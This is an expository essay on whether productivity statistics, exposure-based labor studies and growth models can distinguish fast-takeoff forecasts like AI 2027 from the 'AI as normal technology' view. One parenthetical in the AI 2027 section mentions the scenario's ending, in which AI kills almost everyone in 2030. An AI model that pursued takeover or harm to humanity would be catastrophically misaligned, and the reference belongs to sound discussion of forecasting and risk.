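# Productivity statistics and early labor-market effects as tests of AI acceleration

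## The dispute and the measures used to test it

Forecasters and economists disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. Some expect the change within a few years because they think AI will soon take over the research that improves AI. Others expect it to take decades because firms, workers and governments adapt slowly to new technology, however capable it is. Productivity and employment statistics seem like a natural way to settle the dispute. Productivity figures track how much an economy produces for the work put into it. The most relevant employment figures are those for young people starting out in occupations where AI can do much of the work.

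In late 2026 the achievements of AI are hard to reconcile with the state of the economy. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew by that amount between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Brynjolfsson,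 Chandar and Chen also found no economy-wide job displacement in US payroll records through June 2026, as they report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026).

### The two sides, and economists who belong to neither

The fast-takeoff forecasters expect AI to automate AI research and then reach far-beyond-human ability within a few years. Their main text is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company that trains its models above all to be good at AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. *AI 2027* measures this loop with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a laboratory makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the scenario estimates at about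 half of AI progress (the rest comes from more computing power). *AI 2027* also assumes that research has diminishing returns. If ordinary research would reach its limits in five to ten years, a laboratory with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that detail makes any story less likely to come true. At publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, and their median dates were somewhat later.

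On the other side are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after the scenario appeared. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and firms each have their own speed limit. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they divide adoption further. Individual users have to learn new habits, which happens slowly but fairly predictably. Organizations and laws may also have to change, which often requires many parties to act together and may not happen at all. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology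 although the drawbacks of leaving it that way are plain.

Because these obstacles lie outside the AI system, a better system does not remove them. The guide therefore says that people should not adopt the normal-technology view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. By that standard, the Riemann proof is no evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. This may seem a little convenient, but it follows from their argument, and it makes economic data one of the few clear tests their view could fail. Another is whether AI learns to improve itself, since they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it does. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 restatement by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, says that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but still expect human and organizational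 change to set the pace. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and a proof that a computer can verify line by line is about as easy to check as any task can be.

Some economists who study long-run growth agree in part with both sides. Charles Jones of Stanford is close to the fast-takeoff forecasters on what machines might eventually do and to Narayanan and Kapoor on how long the economic effects would take. He grants that machines may come to perform every task a human can, and that US growth, which has held near 2 percent a year for 150 years, could then accelerate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that "weak links" delay the gains. These are the tasks that still depend on people and hold back everything connected to them. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had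 access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody must still decide what to compute. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have developed the idea in a model that treats production as a collection of tasks, which they discussed in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), part of a series of economics talks at Princeton. The economics blog Conversable Economist states the lesson it takes from Jones in the title of its post, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

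### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. If output grows 3 percent in a year and hours worked grow 1 percent, productivity grows about 2 percent, because 1.03 / 1.01 is about 1.02. For changes this small, subtracting the growth in hours from the growth in output is accurate enough. The March issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 while hours fell by 0.2 percent, so productivity rose by 2.8 percent.

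Output per hour can go up simply because workers have more equipment. Economists use total factor productivity (TFP) to take that contribution out. TFP growth is the output growth left over after one accounts for growth in both labor and capital, each weighted by its share of national income:

TFP growth = output growth − (labor's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

If labor receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, and the same economy's stock of machines, buildings and software grew by 3 percent, then TFP growth is 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3), or 1.2 percent. Of the 2 points of labor productivity growth, 0.8 came from giving each hour of work more capital, and the remaining 1.2 came from other sources.

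The distinction matters for AI because the technology needs so much equipment. If companies fill new buildings with computer chips, capital per worker rises, and labor productivity can rise with it even if nobody has found a better way of working. A rise in TFP would be better evidence that AI had changed how firms produce things. But TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it also includes every error in measuring output, hours or capital. Neither measure shows what caused the growth. Growth of 2 percent is consistent with AI having added nothing, or having added half a point in a year that would otherwise have been poor.

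### How researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI

Employment records list people's jobs and pay but normally don't show whether those people or their employers use AI. Researchers therefore score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work current AI could do or how much of it people already use AI for. They usually start with O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation down into tasks.

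One method is to rate the tasks that make up a job. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had people and the model GPT-4 rate whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Their middle measure, β, scores a task 1 if the language model could do this alone, one half if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. In an office job with four equally important tasks, drafting letters might score 1, searching the firm's files and updating customer records one half each, and greeting visitors 0. The job's exposure is the average, 0.5.

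The other method is to look at what people ask AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Handa and colleagues introduced in 2025, matches queries sent to Claude with O*NET tasks and records each task's share of the queries. It also separates requests for Claude to do the work, such as writing a report, from requests for help with it, such as criticizing a draft. Anthropic calls the first kind of use "automative" and the second "augmentative". Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use both the β ratings and the index, prefer "complementary" for the second, because growth economists already use "labor-augmenting" in a narrower technical sense.

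Neither method is clearly better. Ratings cover every task, including those for which nobody has yet tried AI, but they depend on a judgment about what was possible when the raters made it, and models have improved enormously since GPT-4. Usage data record what people do with AI, but they come from one company's customers, who may not resemble the workforce. A question about programming, for example, may come from a student or a hobbyist. The coverage of the data also changes over time. The index's March 2025 release covered only Claude's consumer application, while later releases add queries that other companies' software sends to the model. The later releases therefore reflect choices that employers had already made about AI, so a researcher who uses them to sort occupations is sorting partly by the employer response under study.

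Researchers can use each occupation's exposure score to sort occupations into quintiles, from least to most exposed, and compare employment growth across the quintiles. Software development and customer service are the standard examples of highly exposed work.

A high exposure score is not a prediction of job loss. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, making workers more productive can lower or raise employment in their occupation, depending among other things on how strongly demand responds. If AI halves the hours it takes to build a website, and lower prices lead customers to order 50 percent more websites, total hours of work fall by a quarter. If customers instead order three times as many, total hours rise by half. The exposure score is the same in both cases, and it does not reflect whether any employer has adopted the technology or what adoption costs.

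Comparing quintiles can detect only differences between occupations. If AI reduced hiring by the same proportion in every occupation, there would be no gap between the most and least exposed quintiles. Researchers would have to look for that loss in total employment, where it is much harder to separate from the effects of an ordinary recession.

### When a statistic can tell the sides apart

Even perfect measures would help only where the two sides expect different readings. The standard way to express this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one side is right divided by its probability if the other is right. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's opinion. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

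Suppose two people at a bus stop disagree about whether the bus comes every hour or every ten minutes, and neither knows when the last one left. The chance of seeing no bus in the first minute is 59 in 60 on the hourly schedule and 9 in 10 on the ten-minute one. The ratio is about 1.1, so the empty road is almost no evidence for either schedule. After nine minutes without a bus, the chances are 51 in 60 and 1 in 10, a ratio of 8.5. Someone who began with even odds should now think the hourly schedule 8.5 times as likely as the other. The wait is more informative by the ninth minute because a bus on the ten-minute schedule would very probably have come by then.

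Economic statistics that show little effect from AI pose the same problem, and uncertainty about the fast schedule makes it harder. At a workshop in July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini took part in a two-day search for strongly held near-term disagreements between the two sides, which found none. The resulting joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, shows why. Both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology, spreading gradually from task to task, until somebody builds strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both also accept that if such systems were in use within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They disagree about how anyone could build them. *AI 2027* argues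 that laboratories can do it by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it would take long experience in the real world, which cannot be hurried in the same way.

That disagreement concerns events inside a few companies, which account for a tiny share of a country's working hours. National productivity could stay unremarkable while the loop in the fast-takeoff scenario was already running. More generally, Brookings argues in *Research on AI and the labor market* that businesses adopted the current models so recently that any lasting effect would probably take years to appear in employment or output data, as happened with earlier technologies. An ordinary productivity figure is therefore roughly what both sides would expect as long as strong AGI does not exist, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

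The ratio is harder to calculate than the bus example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so anyone calculating the ratio has to estimate one of its two probabilities for them. The ratio also compares only two views. A measurement that fitted Narayanan and Kapoor's view far better than that of *AI 2027* might fit Jones's view just as well, and Jones thinks growth could still accelerate once the weak links are gone.

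## How faster tasks become measured productivity

When a programmer finishes a task in half the time, national productivity rises only if the firm sells more or uses fewer hours. To sell more, the programmer has to use the freed time for more work, colleagues have to check and release that work, and customers have to pay for it. The firms where this happens also have to make up a noticeable part of the economy. Researchers can follow most of these steps in software development, where AI tools have advanced furthest and programmers leave a dated record of nearly everything they do.

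### From writing code to software that people use

Programmers submit finished work as a "pull request", a proposal to merge their changes into the shared code. Colleagues normally review it before the merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records covering 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

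AI probably did not cause all of that increase, since other things at the company were changing too. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, estimate average effects of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They may well be right, but this leaves the size of AI's contribution much less certain than the doubling of output.

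Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable to AI. It put no limit on spending for the tools, and He and colleagues call their results an upper bound for the industry. Even there, the gain was only 12 percent in code repositories created before 2022, which could be due to chance, compared with about 44 percent in newer ones. A bank whose systems date from the 1990s would probably see a gain closer to 12 percent.

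Most of the gain also took time. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12 percent, and output reached double its earlier level after roughly nine months. Experiments rarely last that long. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day randomized trial at Alibaba in August 2024, in which customer service workers supervised an AI agent. The company gave the system to everyone the day after the trial ended, which left no control group for measuring later effects.

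Another problem with randomized trials of programmers is that they need people willing to do some of their work without AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 (METR 2026). In its follow-up, developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 is over than of the current speedup's size.

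At the company that He and colleagues studied, the extra code piled up at review. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and more of those human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar change in the public code of 224 organizations working on AI, where reviewers now leave about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024.

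If thinner review lets through defects that surface later, part of the gain could be lost to fixing them. He and his colleagues found no sign of this, as developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. Pull requests had not become smaller either, as they would have if developers were splitting their work to meet the target. But these checks do not measure what the added code is worth. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. In the national accounts, statisticians treat such purchases as inputs and subtract them from a firm's sales before counting what it has produced.

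Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further toward the customer. They used activity records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison with non-adopters from the same year would have been less clean, because many of them were presumably using AI privately. The tools came in three generations: programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The effect of adopting all three shrinks at almost every stage:

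| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Some of this shrinkage may come from measuring output in lines of code. If AI writes wordier code than people do, 17 times as many lines represents less than 17 times as much work, and less productivity was lost before release than the table suggests. Still, the bottom row is closest to something a customer could buy, and it shows a gain of 30 percent.

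Demirer and colleagues then checked whether customers used the additional software. New apps increased from mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's, but hardly at all on the fourth, SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people take time to find and adopt good ones, and the data do not show which. The data also exclude software that businesses buy or write for themselves, which is a serious gap.

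National accountants value software that a firm writes for its own use largely by what it cost to produce. If a team writes twice as much of it for the same pay, measured investment in current dollars does not rise. The gain appears in the statistics only when the software helps the firm sell more or spend less on something else.

Evidence from outside programming is more limited but points in the same direction. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports that AI assistance improved customers' experience of the conversation but not how often workers solved the problem. The assistance also disrupted the best performers' work.

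### From one task to the whole economy

Economists usually use Hulten's theorem to add up task-level gains. In the theorem's simplest form, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the affected tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the proportional saving on those tasks. If a task accounts for 5 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the same output costs 1 percent less to produce, and TFP rises by about 1 percent.

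*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. The calculation starts from the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, under which about 20 percent of work, weighted by wages, is exposed to AI. A study of computer vision had estimated that automation would be worth its cost within ten years for 23 percent of the tasks it could technically do. Acemoglu assumes the same fraction for AI in general, which leaves 4.6 percent of work. Two early experiments with chatbots found an average saving in labor costs of 27 percent. Since labor makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total cost saving is about 14 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a TFP gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn,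 and lowers the ten-year gain to about half a percent.

Each of these inputs now looks small. The ratings date from GPT-4, the chatbots in the experiments were even older, and computer vision needs cameras and custom systems that language models don't need. The second column below uses larger values, which are illustrative but plausible given what models can do in late 2026.

| Input | Acemoglu | Larger values |
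|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Part of it where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 60% |
| Labor saved on those tasks | 27% | 50% |
| Labor's share of their cost | 53% | 53% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.4%** |

The result is about 0.6 percent a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024, arrived at a similar 0.7 points a year. Gains of this size would be a large change for an economy whose TFP has tended to grow by less than 1 percent a year since the early 2000s, but they would be far smaller than those expected if machines had taken over research.

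Most of the increase comes from the first two rows, which together raise the share of work that AI affects from 4.6 to 24 percent, a factor of about five. The larger saving per task contributes a factor of less than two. The 60 percent adoption figure is the least well-supported number in the table because it is a guess about how many uses will pay for themselves, which experiments on individual workers cannot measure.

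The labor saved per task depends heavily on which output one counts. Developers who make 2.8 times as many commits in the same time need 64 percent less labor for each commit. Those who produce 1.3 times as many releases need only 23 percent less for each release, slightly below the figure Acemoglu took from the early chatbots. With 23 percent in place of 50, the ten-year gain in the second column falls from 6.4 to 2.9 percent. Much better tools therefore do not guarantee a much larger saving per task when one counts finished products.

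Anthropic made a far larger estimate in November 2025. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average estimated time saving was about 80 percent. Anthropic used a version of Hulten's theorem to extend this to the whole economy, which implied an additional 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year for ten years, and 1.1 points of TFP growth. The calculation assumes that everyone will use AI for every task in the sample and leaves out the time people spend checking or fixing the answers after the conversation ends, both of which bias the estimate upward. It also holds the models fixed at their 2025 level, which biases the estimate downward.

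Two months later Anthropic adjusted for tasks at which Claude fails. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, this lowered the labor productivity figure from 1.8 to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year, and allowing for bottlenecks lowered it further. The difference in saving per task explains most of the gap between Acemoglu's result and Anthropic's original one. The website *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the entire gap to it, but the adoption assumptions matter too, since Acemoglu counted only 23 percent of exposed work and Anthropic assumed universal use.

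These calculations are of little use for predicting when the gains will arrive. Hulten's theorem gives the size of a gain once firms have adopted the technology, and dividing it by ten is only a convenient way to spread it over a decade. If adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, as it usually does, less than a tenth of the gain will arrive in each of the first few years. The theorem also covers only savings on work that people already do. AI that sped up scientific discovery or its own development would raise productivity in ways that neither column of the table includes, and models of explosive growth get their results from these effects. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable answer to a narrower question than the one fast-takeoff forecasters and their critics disagree about.

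### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1 the tasks are complements, meaning that each needs the others, like writing code and reviewing it. For two equally important tasks with outputs A and B, a standard formula for total output is

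Y = (½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of about 0.25 between AI's output at one stage of software development and human effort at the next, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ equal to −3. Suppose A is writing code, B is reviewing it, and both outputs start at 1. If AI doubles A and B stays the same, Y rises to 1.21. If AI multiplies A by ten, Y rises to just under 1.26, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it only to 1.26, because unreviewed code is useless. If σ were 1, a tenfold increase in A would more than triple Y.

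In practice a firm would ease this limit by moving some people from writing to reviewing, as the company that He and colleagues studied did to some extent. The same arithmetic applies to the economy as a whole. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so with an elasticity of one half, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

The history of automation suggests that AI could still matter a lot despite these bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth in US businesses from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any additional tasks. (They asked ChatGPT to decide which tasks machines took over in which year, a step they call "heroic".) So bottlenecks can be automated, and most growth comes from handing one more of them to machines that improve quickly. Automated review at the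 software company is an attempt to do this. The disagreement is about how many bottlenecks remain and how fast they can be automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the weight economists give to these constraints explains much of the distance between the two groups.

Gains may also arrive in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the value of automating one step depends on whether AI can do the steps next to it. Suppose a report takes five steps of ten minutes each, and a person needs five minutes to check any AI output, however many steps it covers. If AI can do the first, third and fifth steps, the report takes 35 minutes instead of 50, because the person does two steps and makes three checks. If AI then learns the other two steps, the person only has to make one check at the end, which takes five minutes. Automating the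 last two steps therefore saves another 30 minutes, twice as much as automating the first three, so extrapolating from the early savings would have underestimated the later ones.

Small productivity gains today are hard to interpret because we would expect them whether bottlenecks will hold for decades or AI is two steps away from automating a whole chain of tasks. Measuring the remaining steps directly, for example by tracking how much human review AI-written code still needs, would be more informative than waiting for total productivity to change.

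### The productivity J-curve

Bottlenecks reduce firms' gains, and statistics can miss the gains that remain. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) start from the fact that a major new technology takes a lot of preparation. Firms have to retrain people, redesign procedures and reorganize departments. This work creates assets, because it helps the firm produce more for years, but those assets rarely appear on a balance sheet or in the national accounts.

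Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the business around AI for a year. Measured output falls to 90 with the same hours, so productivity appears to have dropped by 10 percent, although the ten workers have been producing something useful. The next year they return to their old jobs and the firm makes 110 units. Productivity now appears to have jumped by 22 percent, but part of that jump is the return on an unrecorded investment. On a graph over time, measured productivity first dips below its true path and later overshoots it, which gives the J-curve its name.

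For TFP growth, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson derive the size of the error:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here zI/Y is measured investment in the technology as a share of output, and λ/z is the full value a firm creates for each dollar of that investment. If every dollar of computers comes with two dollars' worth of unrecorded training and reorganization, λ/z is 3. Suppose measured AI investment is 1 percent of output and grows by 40 percent a year, while the stock of AI capital grows by 15 percent. The error is 2 × 0.01 × 0.25, or half a percentage point, so TFP growth of 1.2 percent would be measured as 0.7 percent. Some years later, investment might be 2 percent of output and growing by only 5 percent, while the stock still grows by 15 percent. The error is then 2 × 0.02 × (−0.10), and the same 1.2 percent would be measured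 as 1.6 percent. Once investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if the unrecorded investment continues.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate hidden investment from stock market values. If a firm's market value exceeds the cost of replacing its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. In the published version (2021), they find that adjusting for hidden investment in computer hardware and software raises the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. In their 2018 draft, they also calculated how much hidden AI investment would explain the whole slowdown in US output growth between the years before the 2008 recession and the 2010s. The missing output was $107 billion a year, and firms were investing $26 to $39 billion in AI, so each recorded dollar would have needed 2.7 to 4.1 dollars of hidden investment. They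 thought this was possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, and in a revised version they call the effect of AI on the statistics small but growing.

AI investment has since become far larger, so the J-curve could matter much more now. But the stock-market method is least reliable when people most want to use it, because if investors are paying too much for AI companies, the method counts the excess as hidden capital.

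The J-curve is sometimes a convenient excuse for a technology that has not delivered, because it fits both weak productivity now and strong productivity a few years later. It also favors neither fast nor slow forecasts of AI's effects. Fast-takeoff forecasters can use it to explain why large gains have not shown up in official figures, but the hidden investment consists of the slow organizational change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to set the pace. When factories adopted electricity, redesigning them took a generation.

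### What firms report

Surveys of executives can provide evidence on productivity without relying on the national accounts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Central banks ran the survey in three of the countries and a university ran it in the fourth, all with the same wording. About 70 percent of firms used AI, according to NBER's summary of the survey, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. But nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

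That is less surprising given how little the executives used AI. More than two thirds used it regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what an executive got done in those hours, the gain would be only about 4 percent of a week's work, and few people could distinguish that from everything else that affects a business. A firm may also count as an adopter when a handful of employees use a chatbot, so the 70 percent figure is a poor measure of how much work has changed. A high adoption rate among firms therefore does not justify using a high share of affected tasks in the Hulten calculation.

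The same executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict it will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. These figures are consistent, since a firm that produces 0.8 percent more with 0.7 percent fewer people raises output per worker by about 1.5 percent. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. By contrast, employees who answered a similar question expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

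The executives' prediction of 1.4 percent over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year, which is several times what Acemoglu's inputs imply and well below even Anthropic's reduced estimate. The prediction deserves only modest weight, because the executives answered before most 2026 models existed and managers have no special skill at forecasting technology. Their reports about the past are better evidence, though a manager could easily miss an improvement of one percent.

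For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US executives, most of them chief financial officers, and asked what changes AI had already caused at their companies and what changes they expected from it. They found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Within firms, skilled technical jobs were replacing routine clerical ones.

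## What each side forecasts, how large and by when

The executives who expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent within three years have made a checkable forecast. The main participants in the dispute have mostly been vaguer. Kokotajlo and his co-authors date almost every event in *AI 2027* but seldom say how large its economic effects are. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades and don't estimate their size. Most of the usable numbers come from outside the two camps, mainly from economists and forecasters surveyed in the winter of 2025–26.

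### Jobs, markets and growth in AI 2027

Through the end of 2026, the economy in the scenario looks fairly ordinary. AI has begun to take jobs but has also created new ones, and the stock market has risen 30 percent over the year. The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches, although people who can manage teams of AIs and check their work earn a great deal. The scenario gives no figure for unemployment or junior jobs lost. The stock market rise is the only one of these forecasts precise enough to be clearly right or wrong, and it is poor evidence about AI's real effects because share prices can rise if investors expect a takeoff that never comes.

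In March 2027 the fictional company, OpenBrain, has an AI that codes better than any human, and by June AI has sped up its work on algorithms tenfold. But OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, so the first half of the year brings almost no economic news, and in May government officials still see "some breathing room before any job loss".

In *AI 2027*, that changes in July, when OpenBrain releases a cheap model that outperforms the company's typical employee. Hiring of new programmers has "nearly stopped", new apps and business software flood the market, and consultants who help firms adopt AI are more successful than ever. In August the stock market is in a historic boom. By the December holidays, *AI 2027* says "GDP is ballooning" but again gives no figure. Even in a scenario this fast, hiring does not collapse until about four months after AI masters coding, and the delay results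 from one company's choice of release date.

The scenario describes the size of the economic effects only from 2028, in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing its Chinese rival. By the middle of that year, GDP growth is "stratospheric" and people are losing their jobs. Superintelligent AI converts existing factories to make robots, much as the United States converted car plants to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and the robots then help build more factories. By the end of 2028, the factories produce a million robots a month, and this robot economy would double in about a year even without outside trade. One reference point is the car industry, where a plant takes less than a year to produce vehicles that together weigh about as much as the plant.

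Altogether, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, which is a factor of about 32. The authors put the doubling time of today's economy at about twenty years, so at the new rate it would double in seven or eight months. (This ending closes with AI killing almost everyone in 2030.)

Kokotajlo and his co-authors think their forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterward, because the earlier part mostly extends existing trends. For 2027, they think AI could plausibly progress up to about five times faster or slower than they describe. At the slow end, the events they describe for 2027 would take until the end of 2031. Such a wide range makes the scenario hard to test with statistics.

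Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, has since compared the scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measurable progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group averaged by category because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power; counting each prediction equally gives 75 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June, as predicted. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent.

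Both reviews came too early to grade the predictions about junior engineers and stock prices in late 2026, so the authors have no record yet on jobs or productivity. Their record on AI companies' revenue is decent.

If events continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, counting from its publication in April 2025, the hiring freeze of July 2027 would arrive in April 2028 and the GDP boom of December 2027 in late 2028. Kokotajlo's own forecast is also later than 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. It also clarified that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible,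 so a delay caused by regulation would not show the forecasts to be wrong.

### How growth models reach explosive growth

Growth 32 times faster than today's has no precedent, but fairly standard growth theory can produce rates far above historical ones once machines replace workers. Investment normally runs into diminishing returns. A firm can buy more computers but cannot manufacture people to use them, and the third screen on a desk adds less than the second. If AI and robots can do the work, the workforce becomes something that a firm can also buy. Growth then depends on how quickly the economy's equipment can pay for more of itself:

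growth rate = (share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of equipment) − share of equipment that wears out each year

Suppose a fully automated economy produces a dollar of output a year for every dollar of equipment, reinvests 40 percent of its output and loses 15 percent of its equipment to wear each year. It grows by 25 percent a year and doubles about every three years. Growth depends heavily on how productive the equipment is. If each dollar of equipment produced only 50 cents of output a year, the economy would grow by 5 percent a year.

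AI that does research adds another feedback loop. More output pays for more AI researchers, their ideas make the equipment more productive, and the growth rate keeps rising. If the first doubling of output took eight years and each later one took half as long as the one before, output would become infinite after sixteen years. Some physical limit would prevent that, but growth could become extremely fast before reaching it.

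*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several models of this kind. Trammell and Korinek showed in 2023 that automating both production and research could make growth faster than exponential. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) gave roughly even odds that growth would far exceed recent rates by 2100 if somebody builds AI that can broadly substitute for human labor. In a 2024 model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. These results describe what would follow from a certain kind of AI and are not forecasts for this decade.

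The research group Epoch AI released the GATE model in 2025 to connect such growth to the development of AI year by year. In the model, spending on chips and research raises "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and investors put some of the extra output back into chips and research. The model assumes that investors look ahead, so they may spend enormous sums on AI well before it pays off.

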